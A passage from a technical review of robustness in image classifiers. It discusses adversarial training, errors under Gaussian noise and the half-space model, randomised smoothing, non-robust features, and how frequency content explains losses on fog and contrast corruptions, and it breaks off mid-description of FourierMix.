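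If corruption accuracy follows clean accuracy, as Kireev and colleagues argue, a network like this should also have lost much less of its robustness to corruptions. The scores released with the model can't confirm this because they cover only clean images and L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks. Current evidence shows that scale greatly reduces the loss in clean accuracy, but it is only plausible that scale also reduces the loss in corruption accuracy.

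Scale also helps without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on six kinds of image change, including ImageNet-C. They measured how often a change made a model mislabel an image it had previously labelled correctly. In their fits, this failure rate fell by about 3 points with ten times more training data and by about 13 with a model ten times larger. Larger models are often trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some models trained on carefully selected images also did better than others trained on far more images. A developer who cares only about corruptions would probably gain more from a larger model and better data than from adversarial training.

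None of these large-scale results tests Kireev and colleagues' main claim, because the adversarially trained networks all used the standard radius for ImageNet defences, 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still used that radius to train its four main networks, and took 17 more from a leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under attack at the same radius. The most useful missing experiment is a radius sweep on a large modern network, starting well below 1/255.

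## Does error in noise explain errors close to clean images?

Kireev and colleagues use the half-space model to explain why small training perturbations help with large noise. Ford and colleagues use it to explain why adversarial examples exist at all. Their argument has these steps:

1. Networks mislabel a measurable share of the noisy copies of an image.
2. Near the image, the error set is close to a half-space, out to the distance that the noise reaches.
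3. The nearest error is therefore about −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) from the clean image, where μ is the error rate in noise with standard deviation σ.

The conclusion follows by simple arithmetic if networks err in noise around most images and their decision boundaries are flat enough. Both premises need testing. Even if both hold, the argument may not explain the most interesting part, which is why networks err in noise.

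### How many images have errors in noise

A few very hard images could account for an average error rate. To check this, Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1 and measured its error rate in the same noise for each test image. About 40% of the images had an error rate of at least 0.1%, and the formula predicts an error within 0.31 of each of them. It predicts a greater distance for the other 60%. The errors are spread across many images, even though the network was trained on this noise.

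The evidence is clearer for heavy noise on photographs. An ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise at σ = 0.6 labelled 59.7% of test images correctly with that noise added, compared with 73.3% of clean ones. The formula requires an error rate in noise of 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be 5 away, and this network's rate was about 40%.

### From noisy images to clean ones

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the distance from a noisy image to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean image. Using it to explain errors close to clean images therefore depends on the measured shape of the boundary.

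The half-space formula can greatly underestimate the distance to the nearest error, as the earlier example of a classifier whose errors all lie outside a sphere shows. If the sphere's radius is 5.54, the typical length of CIFAR-10 noise with σ = 0.1, the classifier gets about half of all noisy copies wrong. The formula then gives a distance of zero, but the nearest error is 5.54 from the clean image.

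Widening the sphere by only 6%, to 5.88, cuts the error rate to about one in a million. Conversely, a very thin region of errors could come within 0.01 of the clean image yet contain almost none of its noisy copies.

### How flat the boundary has to be

Noise moves an image a long way sideways along the boundary, so even a gentle curve can matter. If the boundary curves with radius r in some direction, a sideways step of length t leads to a place where the boundary has shifted by about t²/2r, either towards the image's side or away from it. The noise takes a step with an average square of σ² in each of about n directions, so the shifts add up to

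average shift of the boundary ≈ n σ² H / 2

where H is the mean curvature. This is the average of 1/r over all directions, with curves towards the image counted as positive and curves away from it as negative.

For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.1, the shift is about 15.4 times the mean curvature H. A mean curvature of 0.015 would therefore shift the boundary by 0.23, the whole distance the formula predicts for a 1% error rate. A sphere with that curvature has a radius of 67, so a short stretch of it would look flat in a plot. The nearly straight edges in Ford and colleagues' two-dimensional slices are thus weak evidence of flatness. Their comparison of attack distances with error rates is much better evidence, because a mean curvature large enough to matter would have moved the points off the predicted line.

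Individual images can still be some way off. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04, which gives a predicted distance of 0.11, and PGD found an error at 0.159. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%.)

Paiton and colleagues directly measured the curvature of the decision boundary at points around 50 CIFAR-10 test images. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, so their effects partly cancel. In ordinarily trained networks, the mean curvature tended to be negative. Boundaries next to adversarial examples curved more than boundaries between two test images.

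If a boundary curves away from the image on average, noise crosses it less often than it would cross a flat boundary at the same distance. The nearest error is then closer than we would estimate from the error rate by assuming a flat boundary. The conclusion that clean images have errors nearby still holds, but the curvature weakens Ford and colleagues' further claim that we need no unusual boundary shape to explain those errors.

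*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) tracks how stable a network's label is along straight lines between images and finds that stability drops sharply near the decision boundary. The paper presents this as strong evidence that adversarial examples lie inside cones or highly curved regions, with natural images outside them. A cone that narrows towards the clean image would contain few noisy copies of it, so the error rate in noise would reveal little about errors close to the clean image. However, the paper presents its full account of these shapes as a conjecture.

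The experiments of Sutton and colleagues offer another check on flatness, and here the deviation has the opposite sign. They prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an image, and we draw random perturbations evenly from a ball of radius δ around it, then

chance that one perturbation crosses the boundary ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation drawn from a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary has at most about a one in ten million chance of causing an error. At that rate, trying 2,000 perturbations per image should produce an error for no more than one image in 5,000. But Sutton and colleagues found errors for about 40% of the vulnerable test images.

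A single flat boundary at the distance the attack found can't account for the 40%. The most likely reason is that the attack missed closer errors, since the recorded distance was the smallest successful change along the attack's own direction. If the nearest errors were a little over a third closer than the attack suggested, a flat boundary would fit the 40%. Many separate boundaries around each image would also raise the predicted error rate, but 50 of them at the measured distance would still leave it far below 40%.

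Together, these measurements support the half-space model as a rough guide to distance in CIFAR-10 networks. They don't show that the boundary is flat in detail, and they provide much less evidence about large modern networks.

### The MNIST exception

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues clearly violates the flatness assumption. Ford and colleagues tested it on several kinds of random change and compared it with an ordinary network.

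| Accuracy on MNIST, in % | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Pepper noise, 20% of pixels | 81.4 | 27.5 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Gaussian noise, only in the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random smooth shifts of the pixels | 89.5 | 93.2 |

The adversarially trained network resists small attacks far better than the ordinary one but does much worse than it in three of the four kinds of noise. Ford and colleagues credit Schmidt and colleagues (2018) with the explanation. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can become robust to small L-infinity perturbations by thresholding, which means treating pixels below some value as black and those above it as white. The network of Mądry and colleagues seems to have learned to do this.

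Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push a black pixel over it, so the attack has no effect. Pepper noise changes fewer pixels but changes them completely, so thresholding doesn't remove the changes. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes a black pixel past 0.5 about 5% of the time, which would turn dozens of pixels in a 784-pixel image white.

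For such a network, the half-space formula fails badly, and frequent errors in noise don't imply a nearby adversarial example. The formula puts the nearest error about 0.23 away from an image with a 22% error rate at σ = 0.3. But if the image is purely black and white, changing even one pixel after thresholding takes a perturbation of L2 length 0.5, so the nearest error is at least twice as far away as predicted.

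This trick should help little on photographs, where intermediate pixel values carry most of the content. But MNIST may not be the only exception, because an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 also lost accuracy on Gaussian noise when Rusak and colleagues tested it.

### What low error rates cost to confirm

Even where the half-space model holds, the predicted distance to the nearest error grows slowly as errors in noise become rarer. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases this distance only from 0.23 to 0.37. Because the normal distribution has thin tails, each equal increase in distance requires a much larger proportional cut in the error rate than the last.

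Confirming such low error rates soon becomes impossible. A researcher who sees no errors in 1,000 noisy copies can't tell an error rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. For each distance, the table gives the number of copies a network must label without a mistake before we can be 99.9% confident that its error rate is low enough.

| Distance to the nearest error | Error rate in noise | Copies needed without an error |
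|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2.3% | 300 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 3 in 100,000 | 220,000 |
| 5σ | 3 in 10 million | 24 million |
| 6σ | 1 in a billion | 7 billion |
| 8σ | 6 in 10¹⁶ | 11 million billion |

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) took 110 seconds to run 100,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image through a ResNet-50. At that speed, confirming a distance of 6σ for one image would take about three months, and 8σ would take nearly 400,000 years. Faster hardware would help with 6σ, but 8σ would still take too long to be practical.

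Stronger noise avoids the problem for moderate distances. A distance of 0.6 is 6σ when σ = 0.1 but only 1.5σ when σ = 0.4, and the corresponding error rate of 7% is easy to measure. For a distance of 5 to equal even 2σ, σ would have to be 2.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Nobody could identify an image with that much noise, so the network's misclassifications would no longer count as mistakes.

### Randomised smoothing as the converse

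Ford and colleagues use errors in noise to predict that an adversarial example is near. The formula they use also gives the radius within which randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies introduced earlier, guarantees that there are no adversarial examples. This guarantee is based on correct answers in noise and holds for the classifier that takes the vote.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by looking for the worst case. Suppose we know only that the original network gives a label to a share p of an image's noisy copies. Among all the networks that fit this, which one would lose the majority after the smallest perturbation? It is a linear classifier, whose boundary is a plane at right angles to the perturbation. That plane lies σ Φ⁻¹(p) from the image, so no shorter perturbation can change the vote, whatever the network. With more than two classes, the guarantee can also use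 the share of the runner-up:

guaranteed radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(share of the winner) − Φ⁻¹(share of the runner-up))

They also prove that these shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a linear classifier with the same shares would violate that guarantee.

In practice, no one can compute the true shares, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them as follows:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the network and note the most common label.
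2. Run 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a value that the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, return the label and the guaranteed radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The computation needed for sampling limits the result here too. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the guaranteed radius is only about 3.8σ. A larger radius therefore requires stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' best results on ImageNet.

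| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Correct and guaranteed, in % | Correct without an attack, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |

A perturbation with an L2 length of 1 can change 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each, so these radii are small for a photograph. But the guarantees hold against every possible attack within them, including untried ones.

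This result confirms the link between noise and attacks, but it doesn't confirm that real networks have flat boundaries. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the original network is linear, the vote gives exactly the same answers as the network. Any robustness that voting adds must therefore come from places where the boundary is not flat. Their smoothed classifiers withstood perturbations much better than an ordinary network with the same architecture. But Cohen and colleagues had also trained the underlying networks on noisy images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from voting.

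### Concentration of measure on clean data

Some theorists have tried to derive the existence of adversarial examples from ordinary test errors, without using noise. Their results rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any set that contains a sizable fraction of them.

The best-known example is *Adversarial Spheres* by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in which the data lie on two concentric spheres. Errors on a sphere stay furthest from the other points when they form a cap. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins about 0.04 from the equator. So if a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, at least half the points on the sphere are within about 0.04 of an error. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extends this kind of result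 to other distributions that concentrate in a similar way.

These theorems apply to clean data, which the noise argument doesn't cover, but nobody knows whether real photographs are distributed as the theorems assume. Ford and colleagues note that such proofs usually deal with toy distributions, and that current networks may be far from the limits the proofs set. That gap would explain how adversarial training can make a network more robust while lowering its clean accuracy, which could not happen if the network were already at the limit. Kindermans and Staats add that points on a high-dimensional sphere don't represent anything a person can see, so the idea of an imperceptible change doesn't apply to them.

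### Why networks err in noise at all

Ford and colleagues explain why errors lie so close to clean images by taking the error rate in noise as given, which leaves open why networks fail on noisy images. This explanation is incomplete, but it is still progress, because errors in noise are easier to measure and less mysterious.

Networks misclassify noisy images partly because ordinary training never includes them. Cohen and colleagues point out that, in high dimensions, moderately strong noise produces images that hardly overlap with natural ones. There is therefore no reason to expect the network to classify them sensibly. But networks trained on noise still make many mistakes on noisy test images, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

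Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the errors come from patterns in the data that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
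- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes each image, within the allowed limit, to make y · f as low as possible.

Some non-robust features help a network classify clean images, but an attacker can reverse them. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint pixel pattern that predicts "dog" equally well.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

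1. Take a training image, for instance of a dog, and pick a target class at random, for instance "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal images with correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images right, where guessing would give 10%. If the perturbations had been meaningless, it should have learned almost nothing useful. In a harder version, every image of a class had the same wrong target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy in the two versions was 87.9% and 64.4%.

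They also did the reverse and built training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy under attack, so adversarial vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

These experiments are strong evidence that networks use predictive patterns people don't notice. They don't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues say so, citing Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one set of network weights.

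Ilyas and colleagues present their account as an alternative to theories based on high-dimensional statistics, but it fits the half-space model well. If two classes differ by 0.4 along a faint pattern and the network puts its boundary halfway, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.2 to cross it. Noise with σ = 0.1 also pushes 2.3% of noisy copies across the boundary. Reliance on a faint but useful pattern would therefore produce both kinds of error, at the distances Ford and colleagues predict. This link is only an inference, because the mislabelled-image experiments measure what attacks exploit and do not test what noise destroys.

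Kindermans and Staats offer a different explanation and test it in a much better controlled experiment. They think adversarial examples arise mainly because perturbations push images outside the range that the task can produce, where training has not fixed the network's behaviour. Experiments on natural photographs can't settle this, because nobody can say exactly which pictures count as possible photographs. They therefore use an artificial task with 60 × 60 pixel images of computer-drawn curves, in which the network has to tell whether each curve crosses itself.

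After training on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet, the network was 98.75% accurate. Its mistakes were mostly on curves that nearly touched or barely crossed. Yet adversarial perturbations with an L2 length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut its accuracy to 12.86%. An attack that could only change the shape of the curve, and so always produced a valid picture, never brought accuracy below 94.8%.

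Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 during training raised accuracy under the 0.15 attack to 92.84%. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, so the noisy training images lie about 32 times further from the clean ones than the attacked images do, and the network saw few images at a distance of 0.15. Training on the distant images also protected the network close to the clean ones, as the half-space model would predict. Kindermans and Staats's interpretation, that the noise widens the range of familiar pictures until it includes the attacked ones, is therefore a little too simple.

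The result is the best evidence that errors in noise and adversarial errors can share a cause, because a single change to the training data removed most of the adversarial errors. It also suggests that adversarial examples don't require hidden predictive patterns, since the task was built to avoid accidental correlations. Kindermans and Staats say only that their results don't contradict Ilyas and colleagues.

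It is doubtful how far this carries over to photographs. When the researchers doubled the resolution to 120 × 120 pixels and doubled the length of the adversarial perturbation to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack with noise training fell to 88.52%. They expect the method to need more and more data as images grow, and ImageNet has far fewer images and many ambiguous labels. They expect more and cleaner data to make noise training only somewhat more effective on a dataset like ImageNet, without eliminating adversarial examples.

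## Why adversarial training hurts on fog and contrast

The half-space model covers random noise, but not corruptions such as fog, which change an image systematically. The training methods that help with noise seriously reduce accuracy on fog and low contrast. The table shows this for three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues tested.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in % | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
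|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, ordinary training | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
| Contrast, adversarial training | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 55.3 |
| Contrast, Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) | 90.5 | 77.1 | 63.7 | 43.7 | 19.4 |
| Fog, ordinary training | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 76.6 |
| Fog, adversarial training | 86.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 44.2 |
| Fog, Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) | 91.5 | 86.1 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 38.0 |

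At the lowest severity, the adversarially trained network is about eight points less accurate than the ordinary one, roughly the same gap as on clean images. At the highest severity, the gap exceeds 30 points, so lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of it. Training with Gaussian noise does less harm than adversarial training at the lowest severity and more at the highest. On the strongest contrast change, the network trained with Gaussian noise classifies 19.4% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

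How much adversarial training reduces accuracy on contrast depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. Ford and colleagues' ordinary network averages 92.2% over the five severities, but *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports only 82.3% for an ordinary network with the same architecture. Both papers report 77.0% for the adversarially trained network, so the average drop is 15 points in Ford and colleagues' paper and five in Yin, Lopes and colleagues'. On fog, both papers report a drop of 17 to 18 points.

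On ImageNet-C, Ford and colleagues tested only training with Gaussian noise, and its effect depended on the file format. When they corrupted images in memory, noise training lowered Inception v3's average accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. On the released JPEG files, both averages fell by less than 0.2 points. Noise training also raised the network's accuracy on JPEG-compressed images by seven points, which probably offset most of the loss on fog and contrast. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ImageNet far more. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy on fog was 6%, down from 46% with standard training.

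### Losses at small training radii

A smaller training radius reduces these losses but doesn't remove them. The table shows results from Kireev and colleagues for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over the five severities.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, in % | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 93.3 |
| L2 adversarial training, radius 0.01 | – | 86.7 | 72.3 | 93.2 |
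| L2 adversarial training, radius 0.1 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 92.0 |
| L2 adversarial training, radius 0.5 | – | 61.5 | 50.5 | 85.4 |
| AdvProp | 94.7 | 88.2 | 68.6 | 92.8 |
| Gradient regularisation | 93.4 | 83.1 | 68.1 | 91.9 |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 93.2 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 91.2 |

At a radius of 0.1, the best radius overall, clean accuracy falls by 1.5 points, but accuracy falls by 11 points on fog and 13 points on contrast. AdvProp avoids most of the loss on fog but still loses 8 points on contrast.

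In their main comparison, Kireev and colleagues average results by corruption category and conclude that adversarial training helps in all four categories, but their detailed results are less favourable. In the digital category, gains of more than ten points on pixelation and JPEG compression hide the loss on contrast. In the weather category, gains on snow and frost nearly make up for the loss on fog, but the average falls slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%.

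### Images as sums of waves

Yin and colleagues explain the losses by the spatial frequencies that each corruption changes. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. For one colour channel of an N × N image with pixel values x(h, w), it is

F(u, v) = Σ_h Σ_w x(h, w) · e^(−2πi(uh + vw)/N)

Here u and v are the number of times the wave repeats down and across the image. F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size is the wave's amplitude, or how strong the stripes are, and its angle is the phase, which determines where they lie. Adding up all the waves gives back the original image. In a 32 × 32 image, the lowest frequency is a uniform grey and the highest is a pattern in which neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark.

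Most of the energy in a photograph (the sum of the squared amplitudes) is in the low frequencies, which make up its broad shapes and shading. Fine texture and sharp edges need high frequencies but contain much less energy. To see which frequencies a corruption affects, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean image from the corrupted one and transform the difference:

- Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency. Photographs have little high-frequency energy, so the noise mostly drowns out fine detail.
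- Many blurs remove or change fine detail, so a larger share of the difference is at high frequencies.
- Fog adds a smooth haze, so most of the difference is at low frequencies.
- Contrast loss pulls every pixel towards the average brightness m, replacing x with m + c(x − m) for some c below 1. The difference is −(1 − c)(x − m), a faint negative of the picture, so it is mostly low-frequency, like the picture itself.

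One hypothesis is that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both teach a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. The network then becomes more robust to noise and blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, but less robust to fog and contrast loss, which affect low ones.

### Adding one frequency at a time

To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive a network is to each frequency separately:

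1. Choose a frequency and make an image that contains only that wave, scaled to an L2 length of 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed length and a random sign, and add it to each test image, treating each colour channel separately.
3. Record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for every frequency and plot the error rates as a heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors on perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both made networks far more robust at high frequencies, but slightly less robust than the ordinary network at the very lowest. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, in a comparison of an ordinary network with noise-trained ones.

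They also added noise of a fixed length that covered a whole band of frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks when the noise was in a narrow band around the lowest frequencies, but it did much worse than the other two when the band was around the highest.

To combine these results with the half-space model, suppose training moves the decision boundary away from the image in the many high-frequency directions but slightly closer in the few low-frequency ones. In a 32 × 32 colour channel, only 49 of the 1,024 independent components repeat three times or fewer across both the image's width and its height, so these low-frequency components receive about 5% of the energy of Gaussian noise. Fog puts most of its energy into them. The same network can therefore become more robust to Gaussian noise and less robust to fog.

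### Filtering experiments

Networks can classify images using either end of the frequency range. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images with most frequencies removed. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like blobs of colour, but networks still classified over 30% of them correctly. With only the highest left, the images were nearly invisible to people until the researchers rescaled the pixel values, yet accuracy reached 50%. The researchers think these high-frequency patterns are probably related to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

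In another experiment, they put a filter in front of the network. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes low ones.

| Accuracy, in % | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
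| CIFAR-10, frosted glass | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet, fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| ImageNet, contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet, frosted glass | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |

The ImageNet results are the best evidence for the frequency account. The low-pass filter lowers accuracy on fog by 17 points, while the high-pass filter raises it by 7, even though both reduce clean accuracy. Without any training on noise or attacks, the low-pass filter also reproduces the main side effects of adversarial training, improving accuracy on noise and blur and reducing it on fog and contrast. Relying on low frequencies is therefore enough to cause this pattern.

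The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. The low-pass filter has the expected effects, but the high-pass filter also lowers accuracy, by two points on fog and four on contrast. Clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points with the high-pass filter, which may explain most of these drops.

### What the frequency account doesn't explain

If frequency were all that mattered, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise whose typical strength at each frequency matches that of the fog corruption.

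| Accuracy on fog, in % | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves but much less accurate on fog at every severity. The heat map therefore can't predict how a network will handle a real corruption at the same frequencies.

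Yin and colleagues suggest that an asymmetry in natural images is the cause. Most of the information in a photograph is at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies and still classify well, but it can't easily ignore low ones. Their filtering experiments support this, since accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. The asymmetry is a good explanation of why training on fog noise might fail to help, but it doesn't clearly explain why that training should lower accuracy on the strongest fog by 28 points.

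Another possible reason is that fog noise matches the strength of each wave in the fog corruption but not how the waves line up. Their alignment determines whether they form a smooth haze or random blotches.

Other weather corruptions also don't fit a simple frequency account well. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues class brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast as roughly low-frequency. Yet in Kireev and colleagues' experiments, L2 adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy on snow by four points and on frost by six. Accuracy on brightness fell by 1.3 points, about as much as clean accuracy. Only fog and contrast showed a large loss. The sharp edges of snowflakes and ice crystals may explain the gains on snow and frost, but they can't explain the small loss on brightness, since a brightness change is about as low-frequency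 as a corruption can be.

Contrast loss may need a separate explanation. It weakens all spatial frequencies in an image by the same factor, so the change is mostly low-frequency only because photographs are. A network trained on noise or attacks may learn to ignore faint patterns, since a perturbation could have produced them. Lowering the contrast makes the whole image faint. This would explain why accuracy on contrast falls as the training perturbations grow. In Ford and colleagues' results, it fell from 58.9% after training with noise at σ = 0.1 to 41.5% at σ = 0.4. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

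### The frequencies of attacks

Yin and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency, in which case removing high frequencies would be a good defence. They attacked several networks with PGD and applied the Fourier transform to the successful perturbations. Perturbations against the ordinary network contained more high-frequency energy than natural images. Those against the adversarially trained network had about the same mix of frequencies as natural images, which are mostly low-frequency.

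Adversarial training thus seems to remove the easiest high-frequency perturbations, leaving attackers with lower frequencies. Even for an ordinary network, filtering out high frequencies wouldn't stop a determined attacker, because the heat map shows errors at nearly every frequency. Yin and colleagues say this is why JPEG compression fails as a defence. They also warn that a perturbation's frequencies depend on how the attack searches for it.

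Adding a single wave to an image can fool a network. Certain strong waves reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. Weaker waves could reduce it to below 30%. This attack needs no gradients and only one try per image.

Later work also found that attacks aren't limited to high frequencies. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, credit Guo and colleagues with showing that attacks still work using only low frequencies. They cite two more recent papers that found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset.

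### When average accuracy and mCE disagree

Because of fog and brightness, adversarial training can appear to help or hurt depending on how researchers average the results. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C experiments, it improves average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsens mean corruption error from 100 to 108. They calculate this error relative to their ordinary network instead of AlexNet.

| Corruption | Error of ordinary network, in % | Error after adversarial training, in % | Ratio |
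|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10.0 | 27.4 | 2.73 |
| Brightness | 5.1 | 13.0 | 2.55 |
| Contrast | 17.8 | 23.0 | 1.30 |
| Shot noise | 32.3 | 17.3 | 0.53 |
| Frosted glass | 43.2 | 19.8 | 0.46 |

A gain of 23 points on frosted glass outweighs a loss of 17 points on fog in the average accuracy. In the mCE, however, the loss on fog counts about three times as much as the gain on frosted glass, because the error on fog was small to begin with. The mCE averages error ratios, and a ratio can fall by at most 1, when the network makes no errors, but can rise by much more. Without fog and brightness, the mCE of the adversarially trained network would be 84 instead of 108.

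This problem is much smaller with AlexNet as the baseline on ImageNet-C. AlexNet already misclassifies about 82% of foggy images, so no network's error ratio on fog can be far above 1. Average accuracy is easier to interpret, but it can hide a large loss on one corruption. Neither number is a good substitute for separate scores for each corruption.

### Training on more varied images

Average robustness can improve without losses on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which trains on a mixture of image transformations that an automatic search selected for clean accuracy. They removed its brightness and contrast transformations because these are too similar to the test corruptions. The table compares AutoAugment with the other methods on CIFAR-10-C.

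| Training | Average accuracy, in % | mCE | Fog, in % | Contrast, in % | Shot noise, in % | Pixelation, in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 100 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| Adversarial | 81.0 | 108 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.9 | 98 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Low-pass filter | 83.0 | 89 | 81.9 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 91.6 |
| AutoAugment | 86.1 | 64 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 78.3 | 70.7 |

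AutoAugment has the best average accuracy and by far the best mCE, and it improves on ordinary training for every corruption except pixelation. It helps less with noise than Gaussian training does. On ImageNet-C, with corruptions applied in memory, it raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%, with gains of 8 points on fog and 12 on contrast.

The low-pass filter beats adversarial training on both summary scores, so much of the average gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C may come from ignoring fine detail.

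AutoAugment's success doesn't prove that a wider range of frequencies caused it. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment made the network less robust at some frequencies, and the remaining transformations may still resemble some of the test corruptions. They also didn't report the network's accuracy under attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether one network can resist both attacks and fog.

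### Certified classifiers under low-frequency corruptions

Randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it, has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues measured it with the average certified radius, the guaranteed L2 radius averaged over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero.

They tested smoothed classifiers trained in three ways, with Gaussian noise alone, with adversarial training added, and directly for a larger certified radius. All three had much smaller radii on low-frequency corruptions than on high-frequency ones, with drops of up to 54% from clean images to the highest severity. When Sun and colleagues repeated the heat-map test with waves of length 4, the average radius stayed below 0.3 throughout the low and middle frequencies.

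They argue that the low-frequency images are not simply too hard, because networks trained for ordinary robustness still classify them accurately. But high accuracy does not guarantee a large certified radius. Reducing the contrast brings all images closer together, so even a perfect classifier must have a smaller radius on low-contrast images, and part of the loss on contrast is unavoidable.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, FourierMix, is a way of altering the training images at all frequencies:

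1. Take the Fourier transform of a training image.
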